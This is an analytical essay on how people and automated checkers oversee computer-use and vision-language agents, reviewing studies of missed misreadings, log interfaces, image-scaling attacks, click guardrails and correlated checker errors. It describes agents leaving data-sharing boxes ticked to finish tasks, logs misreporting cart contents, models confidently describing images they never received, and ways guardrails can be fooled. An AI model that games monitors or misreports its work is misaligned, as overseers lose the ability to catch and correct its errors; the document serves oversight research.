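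Some misperceptions leave no entry in the log. If an agent is told to turn off notifications and misreads the switch as already off, it moves on without clicking, and the reviewer would have to notice the missing click.

Even when a reviewer finds an error, its cause may remain unclear. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that wrote "Caron" for "Cardon" and another that reported an improvement of 6.2 percent when the page gave 2.8 percent. Each agent may have misread the screen, or read it correctly and made the mistake afterwards. One of the paper's error categories combines misreading with miscounting and faulty arithmetic, so the paper's results don't show how many failures were perceptual.

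### Errors with and without a visible result

Some misperceptions are much easier to catch than others. If an agent clicks the wrong icon and a print window opens, the next screenshot is obviously wrong. If it misreads an amount and pays 1,280 euros instead of 1,250, the next screenshot looks normal, and people may notice the error only when they check the accounts.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) measures this delay as the number of steps between an agent's root mistake and when it first recognizes that something went wrong. Ten graduate students in AI labelled the runs using the screenshots and the full history of actions. When two of them judged the same run, they agreed 89 to 99 percent of the time on whether the agent had completed its task. They could still have been wrong when they agreed, because both could have overlooked the same detail, such as a digit.

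In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much a visible failure helps, using programming instead of screenshots. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks missed in two, and had a defect that made the checks fail in the other two. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and had been warned in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correctness.

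They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They dealt readily with the visible failures, but the study's design made those hard to miss, because nobody could submit a task until the checks passed.

Most participants who missed silent defects had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, though they recognized it in only 30. In one task, the agent's billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, rereading the agent's reasoning can't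 reveal the misread invoice amount, which a reviewer can catch only by reading the invoice itself.

How thoroughly people thought they had checked was a better guide to whether they had caught a defect than how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they caught the defect. A developer might therefore learn more by asking reviewers whether they checked a run more carefully than usual than by asking how sure they are.

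A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

The participants and the agent in this study had the same code and task description, and the researchers had planted the defects, so the study shows limits of attention and trust rather than the effects of a perceptual mismatch. Its detection rate also doesn't apply to misreadings, because comparing two numbers, if the reviewer thinks to do it, is easier than finding the one test that breaks a program.

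Errors like these do reach the public. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a login check, written by the coding agent of the company Lovable, that reversed whom to admit and whom to block. The publishing process didn't catch the flaw, and more than 170 applications went out with it.

Asking users about their experience won't reveal how often they overlook an agent's misreadings, because someone who never notices them will report that they don't happen. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated descriptions of 23 kinds of failure. The kinds they considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios and don't measure how often users detect failures.

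### What a clearer display changes

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined whether people find more errors when an agent's log is easier to read. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that shows screenshots next to a written account of its steps.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could intervene at any time. Together, participant and agent got 1 of 9 completed pizza orders wrong, as well as 5 of 10 lists of tuna appetizers and 10 of 12 comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

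The failed pizza order is the nearest thing to a perceptual mismatch in the three studies. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The agent may have misread the cart or assumed that all its clicks had worked. Either way, the participant read the log and believed it, when the browser would have shown the error.

In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. They identified 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed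 reasonable. Reviewers who judge by the process are especially likely to miss a misreading, because an agent that misreads an invoice can do everything else properly.

The third study combined the checklist with highlighted screenshots and compared this new interface with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser freely. Accuracy was 73 percent with the ordinary interface and 77 percent with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy improved only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary interface and none with the new one.

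The participants leaned heavily towards accepting the agent's work. They caught 13 of 24 errors, about as many as they would have caught by guessing, but guessing would also have led them to reject about half of the correct answers. With the new interface, they caught errors faster (in 230 seconds on average instead of 271), but when they missed one, they were more confident than without it (4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6). With so few participants, the true effect on confidence could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

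The new interface could do little about misperceptions. The researchers wrote its checklists and highlights by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly believed it had met it. In the second study, they replaced screenshots that the agent had captured before a page finished loading, or that didn't include text it had cited. This gave participants a fair chance to check the answer, but removed a real difference between the information the agent had and what a reviewer would normally see. These two studies therefore mainly measure attention and trust.

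A second look at the evidence can help reviewers notice failures they missed. Rosset and colleagues asked paid annotators to judge 106 runs of a web agent, with at least two people per run, and then showed them an automated checker's verdict and reasons. The annotators changed 34 (about 17 percent) of their judgements about whether the agent had succeeded, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure.

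One annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at several parcel shops because they sounded like normal services. When the annotator rechecked the screenshots, none of the services appeared there. The study didn't test whether some annotators simply deferred to the checker, so the 31 changes may not all have corrected oversights.

### Watching the agent while it works

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how agents, people, and people overseeing an agent respond to dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The team built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people, who didn't know what the study was about, did the tasks on eight of the sites themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the tasks on the other eight. They could pause a recording,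 and skipping the rest of it counted as overruling the agent.

Averaged over the 16 dark patterns, people avoided 72 percent when working alone and 85 percent when overseeing Operator. The paper states that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its own figures show higher avoidance in ten, the same in four and lower in two. Much of the gain may also be Operator's doing. Without any supervision, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five:

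| Dark pattern | Operator alone | People alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator avoided (average) | avoided | 90% | 98% |
| Pre-selected settings | asked | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | asked | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | asked | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | asked | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | asked | 40% | 25% |

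Each figure for a single dark pattern comes from 10 to 12 people. For example, the apparent drop for registration is from 4 out of 10 people to 3 out of 12.

People nearly always looked closely when Operator asked for confirmation. They also tended to stop the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This meant they could avoid a dark pattern without identifying it.

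Oversight also had drawbacks. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative 66 percent of the time when overseeing Operator, compared with 59 percent when working alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between Operator's written plan and its actions, and often missing some of the actions. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice.

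Tang and colleagues point out that agents don't perceive a page as people do. Some, for example, process the page's code in order, regardless of what stands out visually. But the experiment didn't separate perception from other causes of failure, and some failures clearly had a different cause. Two of the other agents tested, based on Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3, noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing information but left it ticked because they gave priority to finishing the task.

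The narrowing of attention still matters for perceptual errors. If an agent misses a warning at the edge of a page, a reviewer who looks only at where the agent clicked will miss it too.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies deliberately gave the agent and its reviewer different content, and apparently no other published experiment has either. Howard's altered algebra quiz would suit such an experiment, but Howard tested only the assistants. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses mathematically what happens when an agent can inspect things its supervisor can't, but it doesn't show what real supervisors notice.

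An experiment to fill this gap could use three versions of the same task, such as paying the invoice for 1,250 euros:

- **Correct run:** the agent reads 1,250 and pays it.
- **Misreading:** the agent receives a copy of the invoice that shows 1,280 and pays that, while the reviewer's log contains the original.
- **Copying error:** the agent reads 1,250 and states this in its reasoning, but types 1,280.

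Both errors lead to the same wrong payment, so if reviewers notice one more often than the other, the difference would come from how the errors appear in the log. After a copying error, the reasoning contradicts the typed text, whereas after a misreading it contradicts only a picture. Another pair of runs could compare a misreading that opens the wrong page with one that leaves no visible result.

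Reviewers would see these runs mixed with many correct ones, without knowing how many contained errors. They would judge each result, explain what had happened and rate their confidence. Their explanations would show how often they mistake a misreading for careless copying. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar exercise for real review processes, in which reviewers reconstruct a sample of finished runs and the organization measures their accuracy, speed and confidence.

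The experiment would have to be larger than most of those described here. It would need about 170 judgements of each kind of error to have an 80 percent chance of telling a detection rate of 55 percent from one of 40 percent. That is seven times as many as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had for each interface in their last study. Sixty reviewers who each saw three runs of each kind would provide 180 judgements, but judgements by the same person aren't fully independent, so the experiment would need more.

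The researchers could also tell half of the reviewers that the agent sometimes misreads its screen. If those reviewers caught many more of the misreadings, the main problem would be that people don't think to look for them, and a simple instruction might be enough. If they did no better, reviewers would need something that ordinary logs don't contain.

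## Can reviewers be shown what the model saw?

A developer can add the model's view of the input to an ordinary log by showing the reviewer the exact file the model received, a picture of its internal activations, or its own description of the screen.

### The file the model received

After its image-scaling attacks in 2025, Trail of Bits advised developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If an application does transform an image, the company recommends always showing users a preview of what the model receives, even in command-line and programming tools. Two of the Google products it attacked didn't do this. Gemini CLI, a command-line tool, had no preview. Vertex AI Studio showed the full-resolution original instead of the reduced copy, which is arguably worse because it falsely reassures users.

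It is hard to name a product that clearly follows this advice. Microsoft's Copilot Studio follows it in part. Microsoft's *Computer using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* says the product's session replay shows "exactly what the agent saw and did". According to Microsoft's *Monitor computer use*, the replay is a series of screenshots with the type, coordinates and time of each action. Microsoft doesn't specify whether these screenshots are the original captures or the copies sent to the model, and the replay shows exactly what the agent saw only if they are the copies.

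A preview is easy to produce because the application already has the file. Storage and privacy are bigger concerns, so Copilot Studio lets customers leave screenshots out of its detailed logs. By default, it deletes those logs after seven days. If someone finds a wrong payment in the monthly accounts, the replay may already be gone, although the separate transcript of the run also contains screenshots.

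If the reviewer of the 1,250-euro invoice opens the reduced copy and finds the amount smudged, they can guess why the agent paid 1,280. The software should probably show the copy before the original, since someone who has just read 1,250 may see the same figure in the smudge. The same display could show the frames sampled from a video, or a PDF's extracted text beside the page, with words that appear in only one of them highlighted. Reviewers rarely have time to compare every pair of files, so the software should flag pairs with more than trivial differences.

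Screenshots are often only part of the input, because many agents also receive the page's structure, a text listing of its buttons, fields and labels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, edited this listing for 120 items from real web pages so that it contradicted the screenshot. In one case a control read "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget Truck" in the structure. The seven models tested answered correctly 85 to 93 percent of the time from the screenshot alone. Given both sources, they switched to the structure's version on 30 to 75 percent of the items they had read correctly (51 percent for GPT-5.4). Two people who received both sources followed the structure only 3 percent of the time.

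Even without any editing, the page structure can also differ from the screenshot. On live pages with a clock, counter or price ticker, the structure can be a few seconds older. Four open models reported the outdated value in 38 to 88 percent of 42 such cases. A reviewer with only the screenshots would conclude that the agent had misread a clearly printed number, so the log has to include the structure as well, with the time of each capture.

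Tools can pass on other false information. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 88 of 335 failures to tools that gave the agent evidence that was nonexistent, out of date or not tied to the right object on the live screen. One agent, Clevrr-Computer, always gave its model a screen size of 1920 × 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. An image preview would not reveal this error, because the wrong size reached the model as text.

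A transcript can mislead someone reviewing a voice conversation. OpenAI warns that a separate speech-recognition model transcribes what users say to its Realtime voice models, and that the transcript is a rough guide that may differ from what the voice model understood. In *Gemini Live API*, Sathurshanath, a user of Google's voice service, describes saying "My wifi doesn't work" and seeing it transcribed as "My wife isn't well", although the model responded correctly about the wifi. A reviewer who read only the transcript would think the model had ignored news that the user's wife was ill. The log should therefore keep the audio that the model received.

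A preview shows only the differences that arise before the model runs. If the image is sharp and the model miscounts the mugs in it, or relies on a pattern that people can't see, the preview will look normal. It may strengthen the reviewer's belief that the model saw what they see.

### Pictures of the model's activations

To show differences that arise inside the model, a developer has to turn its activations into something a person can understand. Saliency maps are the best-known attempt, but in the experiment by Folke and colleagues they only raised people's accuracy at predicting errors to about chance. They also show where a model responded but not what it found there. A map that highlights the amount on an invoice looks much the same whether the model read 1,250 or 1,280.

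Showing reviewers a reconstruction seems more direct. Researchers train a second network, a decoder, to turn the vision encoder's output back into an image. Details missing from that image may be ones the encoder discarded. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to compare two related families of encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and reports that encoders trained on image-based tasks kept significantly more of the image than those trained on other tasks, such as matching pictures to captions.

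The decoder has to learn what images look like, so it can fill gaps with plausible content. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes training the connecting part of such a decoder on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. If a decoder like this produced a crisp "1,250", the digits might have come from the encoder's output or from the decoder's guess. A blurred result is just as ambiguous, because the decoder may have failed to recover information that the language model can use.

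How well reconstruction works also depends on the model's design. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) found that a decoder could recover image structure from models that feed patches to the language model without a separate encoder. The same kind of decoder recovered far less from Qwen3-VL and InternVL, which have encoders, and using finer grids or more tokens didn't eliminate the difference. This helps protect users' privacy but makes reconstructions less useful to reviewers, since many vision-language models have encoders. A developer who wants to use reconstructions could test them on two copies of a screenshot that differ in one digit. If the reconstruction changes with the digit, the information is present at the stage being decoded, though later stages may ignore it.

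Software could list named concepts, such as "red" or "cube", that it finds in a model's activations, without needing to draw a picture. *iLens* (2026) recovered object shapes, colours, identities, attributes and relations from intermediate stages of 14 models, more accurately on average than earlier methods. But these tests used concepts that people had chosen in advance. Models also have features that nobody has named, and reviewers would have to work out what those mean from examples.

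### Can people understand a model's features?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on six image encoders. Two learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which learn from broad data and serve many purposes: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and CLIP and SigLIP, which both learned from captioned images.

Earlier studies had shown people examples of images that strongly activated a feature and asked which of two new images would also do so. Colin's team repeated this with uninformative examples, so people should have had to guess. They still scored 60.0 percent on one model and 53.6 percent on another, because they could rule out the wrong image. Elimination could therefore be mistaken for understanding, as with the lists of labels for fooling images.

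The new experiments removed the alternatives. The team first used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features of which only a few are active at once. They took 559 photographs and chose the three features that mattered most to each model's classification of each photograph. For each feature, a participant saw an artificial image that strongly activated it and nine photographs with heatmaps of where it responded. The participant then did one of two tasks:

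- click on the place in a new photograph where the feature would respond
- describe the feature in a few words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5

A click scores 0.5 if the feature's response at the chosen point equals its average over the photograph, and 1 if the response there is the strongest. Suppose the average response is higher than the response at 60 percent of the pixels, and the response at the chosen point is higher than at 90 percent. The click then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.875. This scoring puts features that respond in one small spot and features that respond across half the picture on the same scale. The team scored descriptions by how well they matched the relevant parts of the nine photographs and by how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

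The results come from about 13,400 responses by 377 people. The click scores here are multiplied by 100, so chance is 50. A description unrelated to the feature would score about 0.19 for its match to the photographs.

| Encoder | Clicks | Match to photographs | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Larger, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
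| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below the larger label-trained encoder, which is similar in size, even though they classified photographs better. Colin and colleagues found that people understood features best when each responded to a small, definite area (a correlation of 0.91 with the click scores). Foundation models tend to have more diffuse features that mix an object with its surroundings. These may help with many tasks, but they make it hard for a person to tell what the highlighted regions have in common. People also did better with encoders that grouped things into broad categories much as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues increased this kind of similarity by training on human judgments.

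Six encoders are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance. Encoders that were better at dividing images into regions tended to have descriptions that matched photographs less well. This correlation (−0.77) was large but not statistically significant, so a trade-off remains possible. The study does show that a more capable encoder won't automatically be easier to understand. DINOv3 is an encouraging exception, because its training explicitly promotes local features and its click score was almost 9 points higher than DINOv2's.

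People rated their confidence highest for DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features meant. Showing reviewers a model's features could therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate.

Showing reviewers the model's features would also give them a lot to read. For most of these encoders, the team's method allows 38 active features in each of 196 patches, or about 7,400 activations per image. A developer would have to choose which ones to show, and hidden cues like those in the X-ray studies may well be among the features that nobody can describe. These displays also require access to the model's activations, which customers of commercial models usually don't have. The displays could in principle reveal both details that the model discards and evidence that people can't see, but Colin and colleagues tested only whether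 people understood features, not whether they caught more errors.

### The model's own description

Asking the model to describe its input takes only one more request and works with any model that produces text. The main danger is that a fluent description may be a guess.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time, even licence-plate numbers and medical diagnoses. The descriptions were indistinguishable from descriptions of real images. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy without any images. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models sometimes ignore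 images they do receive, though they don't claim that models never use them. If a screenshot fails to upload, a reviewer won't be able to tell from a convincing description of it.

Training can make models less likely to answer when an image is blank or doesn't match the question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) trained ten open models to decline in these cases. The models answered as if they had the right evidence for 45 to 88 percent of such images before training, and for 3 to 18 percent afterwards. Most of the remaining failures involved the right kind of image but the wrong one, such as last month's invoice in place of this month's. The training also made models decline some valid images. Four versions of one model declined between 3.5 and 25 percent of them.

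A reviewer can also ask the question again without the image, as Asadi and colleagues suggest. If the answer stays the same, the image may have contributed nothing, though some correct answers are predictable without it. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models that did receive the image. Simple classifiers that judged one response at a time were right 72 and 61 percent of the time, where chance is 50. Classifiers that compared two responses to differently worded versions of the same question reached 92 and 77 percent. A reviewer usually has only one response, so the single-response figures are more realistic.

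Even when a model uses the image, its explanation may leave out what influenced its answer. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) edited the details that models cited as reasons and checked whether their answers changed accordingly. Across 120 examples, they found substantial gaps between the stated reasons and the models' behaviour.

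The details a description omits can matter more than those it includes. In an example from *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), a model wrongly answered that a photograph showed noon, citing the shadows and the presence of a clock but not the time on it. People who judged such answers without seeing the image were 11.1 percentage points more accurate when they also saw a score for how many of the stated details another model could confirm and how well the explanation ruled out other answers. They also accepted wrong answers 15.4 percentage points less often. A reviewer who can open the image has an advantage over these participants only if the description includes the detail that decides the question.

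### Asking before or after

Asking a model to describe the evidence before it answers can make its explanation more open without improving the answer. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond What They Say* by adding misleading hints to questions about coloured shapes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the suggested wrong answer for 39 of 40 pictures it had previously got right, and in six cases it mentioned none of the hints. When asked to give its evidence and acknowledge any hints first, it still chose the suggested wrong answer for 39 pictures, but mentioned a hint every time. Across 12 combinations of models and tasks, asking for evidence first increased these errors in seven and reduced them in three.

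*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) kept the instructions the same and changed only whether the explanation or the answer came first. For captions that contradicted an image, putting the explanation first raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 52.1 to 79.2. In one test of matching a caption to one of two images, it lowered accuracy from 82.5 to 55.5 percent. Asking for a description can change the answer, so a developer who adds such a request to an agent should then retest the agent.

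Both studies used question answering with fairly small models, and neither compared asking a computer-use agent to describe the screen before it acts with asking afterwards. Asking beforehand still lets someone stop a wrong payment before it goes out. A model asked afterwards can also see the action it took, and may describe a screen that justifies that action.

There is some evidence that stated beliefs predict actions. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 120 conflicts between screenshot and structure. The model clicked the wrong element 65 percent of the time when its stated belief followed the structure, and 26 percent of the time when that belief followed the screenshot. When GPT-5.4 gave the structure's version, it never named the screenshot as its source.

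The most useful description for a reviewer is probably a short statement of the facts that the next action depends on, such as "amount due: 1,280 euros". It doesn't have to be a faithful account of how the model arrived at the figure, because the reviewer can check the figure against the invoice before the payment is made, whether the agent misread the invoice or made the number up. This check fails if the agent then types something else, or if the reviewer misreads the invoice in the same way.

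## Can independent checks catch what the agent misperceived?

An agent that clicks the wrong button because it misread the screen may well misread it again when it checks the click. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-policing circular, because the same perception drives both the action and the safety check. A separate check avoids the problem only if it independently determines what the agent is about to do and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes.

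### Acting on the wrong object

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority has tricked into misusing its own. A computer-use agent could easily become one because it often works inside its user's accounts. Liu and colleagues define a visual confused deputy as an agent that authorizes an action because it has misread the screen. In their notation, the model receives a screenshot s′ and produces an action *a* = f(s′). The failure occurs when the coordinates in *a* fall on a different element of the real screen than the intended one.

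Ordinary access controls can't prevent this, because they receive only a click at (728, 410), which could be harmless or disastrous depending on what is at that spot on the screen.

There are three possible causes. The model may make a grounding error, someone may have altered the screenshot before the model received it, or the screen may change between the capture and the click. The definition doesn't cover an agent that clicks the right field but types an amount it has misread.

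Liu and colleagues state that 56.7 percent of agents' actions miss their target, citing *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025). But that figure appears to be the share of tasks that the benchmark's best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed for any reason, including bad planning. The model completed 43.3 percent of the tasks, and the benchmark doesn't report missed clicks. Liu and colleagues also cite grounding scores, but these come from older models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL and don't describe current agents.

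### A guardrail outside the agent

The guardrail that Liu and colleagues propose intercepts each click before it happens. It receives the screenshot, the coordinates and the agent's written reasoning, and makes two separate judgments:

- The image channel cuts out the area around the click, encodes it, and finds the most similar picture in a reference collection of permitted and restricted buttons.
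- The text channel encodes the agent's reasoning and finds the most similar description in a list of safe and dangerous actions, such as "save the current document to disk" or "disable the system firewall protection".

The guardrail blocks the click if either channel finds a match on the restricted side. Both channels use small encoders that are separate from the agent's model, and the whole check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre chip.

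Letting either channel block a click covers two situations. If the agent writes that it is closing a window but the click lands on a red "Reset credentials" button, the image channel should block it. Only the text channel can detect the problem when the agent writes that it is sending stolen passwords and clicks an ordinary "Send" button.

The main test used 260 screenshots of professional software, with one correct click and three wrong ones simulated on each. The best version relied on the image channel and used the text channel only to add blocks. It blocked 87.4 percent of the wrong clicks (its recall) and allowed 88.8 percent of the correct ones. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of blocks that were justified, was 0.915.

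That score depends heavily on the share of clicks that are wrong, which was three-quarters in the test. If an agent got 5 percent of its clicks wrong and the guardrail's rates stayed the same, then out of 1,000 clicks it would block 44 of the 50 wrong ones and 106 of the 950 correct ones. Fewer than a third of its blocks would be justified, and the F1 score would fall to 0.44. An agent's real misclicks may also be harder to catch than simulated ones. Liu and colleagues found that the remaining errors were concentrated on toolbar icons and other small targets.

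In 20 scenarios with identical grey buttons labelled "Send", "Confirm" or similar, the image channel missed every dangerous click, while the text channel classified all 20 correctly. But the agent's reasoning in these scenarios stated the danger openly. An agent that has misread the screen will usually give innocent reasons, because it believes it is doing the right thing. If it means to click one grey button and clicks another, neither channel is likely to detect the mistake.

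In a smaller test of 13 scenarios, the guardrail blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six safe ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the seven was a real mismatch between intention and target, where the click fell on "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". The guardrail blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous whatever the agent intended. It therefore seems better at recognizing dangerous buttons than at catching misperceptions.

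Liu and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the guardrail. It can't check typed text, so the payment of 1,280 euros would pass. It judges each click separately, so it would miss a series of clicks that is harmful only as a whole. Someone could design a button to fool its encoders. It recognizes only the kinds of buttons and actions in its reference collections, which each organization has to compile. Adding more examples doesn't always help, since the guardrail blocked more of the safe actions when the team doubled the list of text descriptions.

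### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Adding a checker can look more effective than it is. Suppose an agent makes an error on 5 percent of its steps and a checker misses 10 percent of errors. If the two fail independently, an undetected error remains on 0.5 percent of steps (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005).

Now suppose the checker shares half of the agent's errors, meaning that whatever made the agent misread the screen also misleads the checker. All of those errors get through, which is 2.5 percent of steps. The checker still misses a tenth of the other half, another 0.25 percent, so the total is 2.75 percent. In general, if the agent's error rate is *p*, the checker shares a fraction *s* of the errors and misses a fraction *m* of the rest, the rate of undetected errors is

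*p* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

A second checker of the same quality multiplies the last term by *m* again, but it does nothing about errors that all three systems share:

| Share of the agent's errors that the checkers share | Undetected with one checker | Undetected with two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% of steps | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.95% | 0.55% |
| 25% | 1.63% | 1.29% |
| 50% | 2.75% | 2.53% |

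When half of the errors are shared, the second checker doubles the work of checking but removes less than a tenth of the remaining errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models that grade other models' work, where additional judges help less than you would expect from their number.

The 10 percent can be misleading if the developer measures it on the wrong errors. A checker might catch 90 percent of the mistakes that people planted or another model made. But if it also makes half of this agent's mistakes, it would catch only 45 percent of them. The developer has to test the checker on a sample of the agent's real errors, which people have to find first.

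### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested whether six open vision-language models ignore the same visual evidence. For each question about an image, software located the relevant region and blurred it. Zhang then compared the model's probabilities for the next piece of text before and after:

VSI = KL( f(· | *x*, *q*) ‖ f(· | *x*_σ, *q*) )

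Here *x* is the image, *q* is the question and *x*_σ is the blurred version. KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is 0 when they are identical. A low score means blurring the evidence hardly affected the model's answer. Scores were below 0.05 for 40 to 97 percent of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark.

The models tended to have low scores on the same questions. When Zhang ranked the questions by score for each model, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.40. The average was 0.51 for models from the same family and 0.37 for models from different families, so choosing a checker from another developer would reduce the overlap but not remove it.

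This isn't direct evidence of shared errors, because a model can ignore the image and still answer correctly. On one benchmark, which asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL got 10.5 percent wrong in the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive to blurring, and none wrong in the fifth where it was most sensitive. The pattern reversed on a benchmark built from CLIP-blind pairs, with 15 percent wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25 percent in the most sensitive.

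Swapping the vision encoder may not be enough to make a checker independent. Zhang took 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive and trained simple classifiers on the output of each model's own encoder. They could tell blurred images from clear ones 72 to 79 percent of the time, but the models' most likely answer changed for only 2 to 11 percent of the questions. The encoders had registered the change, and the language parts mostly didn't use it. (Detecting blur is easier than reading the blurred detail, so this doesn't prove that the encoders had kept the answer.)

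*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports an experiment in which six vision-language models judged wrong answers about medical images without knowing which model had produced each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. For one of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, the odds of acceptance were 4.36 times as high for its own errors. If it accepted 20 percent of the other models' errors, it would accept about 52 percent of its own. A second copy of the agent's model is therefore a poor choice of checker.

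It is less clear how much the errors of separately developed models overlap, and the available results come from grading text. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of automated judge.

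A developer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* does this by counting contradictions that models share. If an agent and its checker both answer yes to "Is the switch on?" and yes to "Is the switch off?", they must share at least one error. The count is only a minimum, because if both models consistently misread the switch in the same way, neither model's answers are contradictory.

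### Images matched to several models at once

Metamers can also be used to study what models ignore in common. Suppose an image consists of three numbers. One model registers only the first two, and another registers only the last two. An image that matches a reference in both models must have the same three numbers as the reference, so the second model detects changes the first one misses. If both models register the same two numbers, the third can take any value without affecting either model, and the second model adds nothing as a check.

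*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* applies this idea to real image classifiers. The method matches the image to one model for ten steps, moves to the next model, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. The experiments compared sets of convolutional networks, which build up an image from local filters, with sets of transformers, which most vision-language models use as their encoders.

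Metamers matched to a late stage of four convolutional networks at once remained recognizable to people, although metamers from a single network usually aren't. This suggests that the four networks mostly ignore different things. Metamers matched to four standard transformers were not recognizable, which suggests that the transformers ignore more of the same things, or that the optimization worked less well on them. If they do ignore more of the same things, a checker with a different design would be better than another transformer.

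The evidence is indirect because the recognition tests used other classifiers and no human participants. In one case, four adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other models still recognized poorly.

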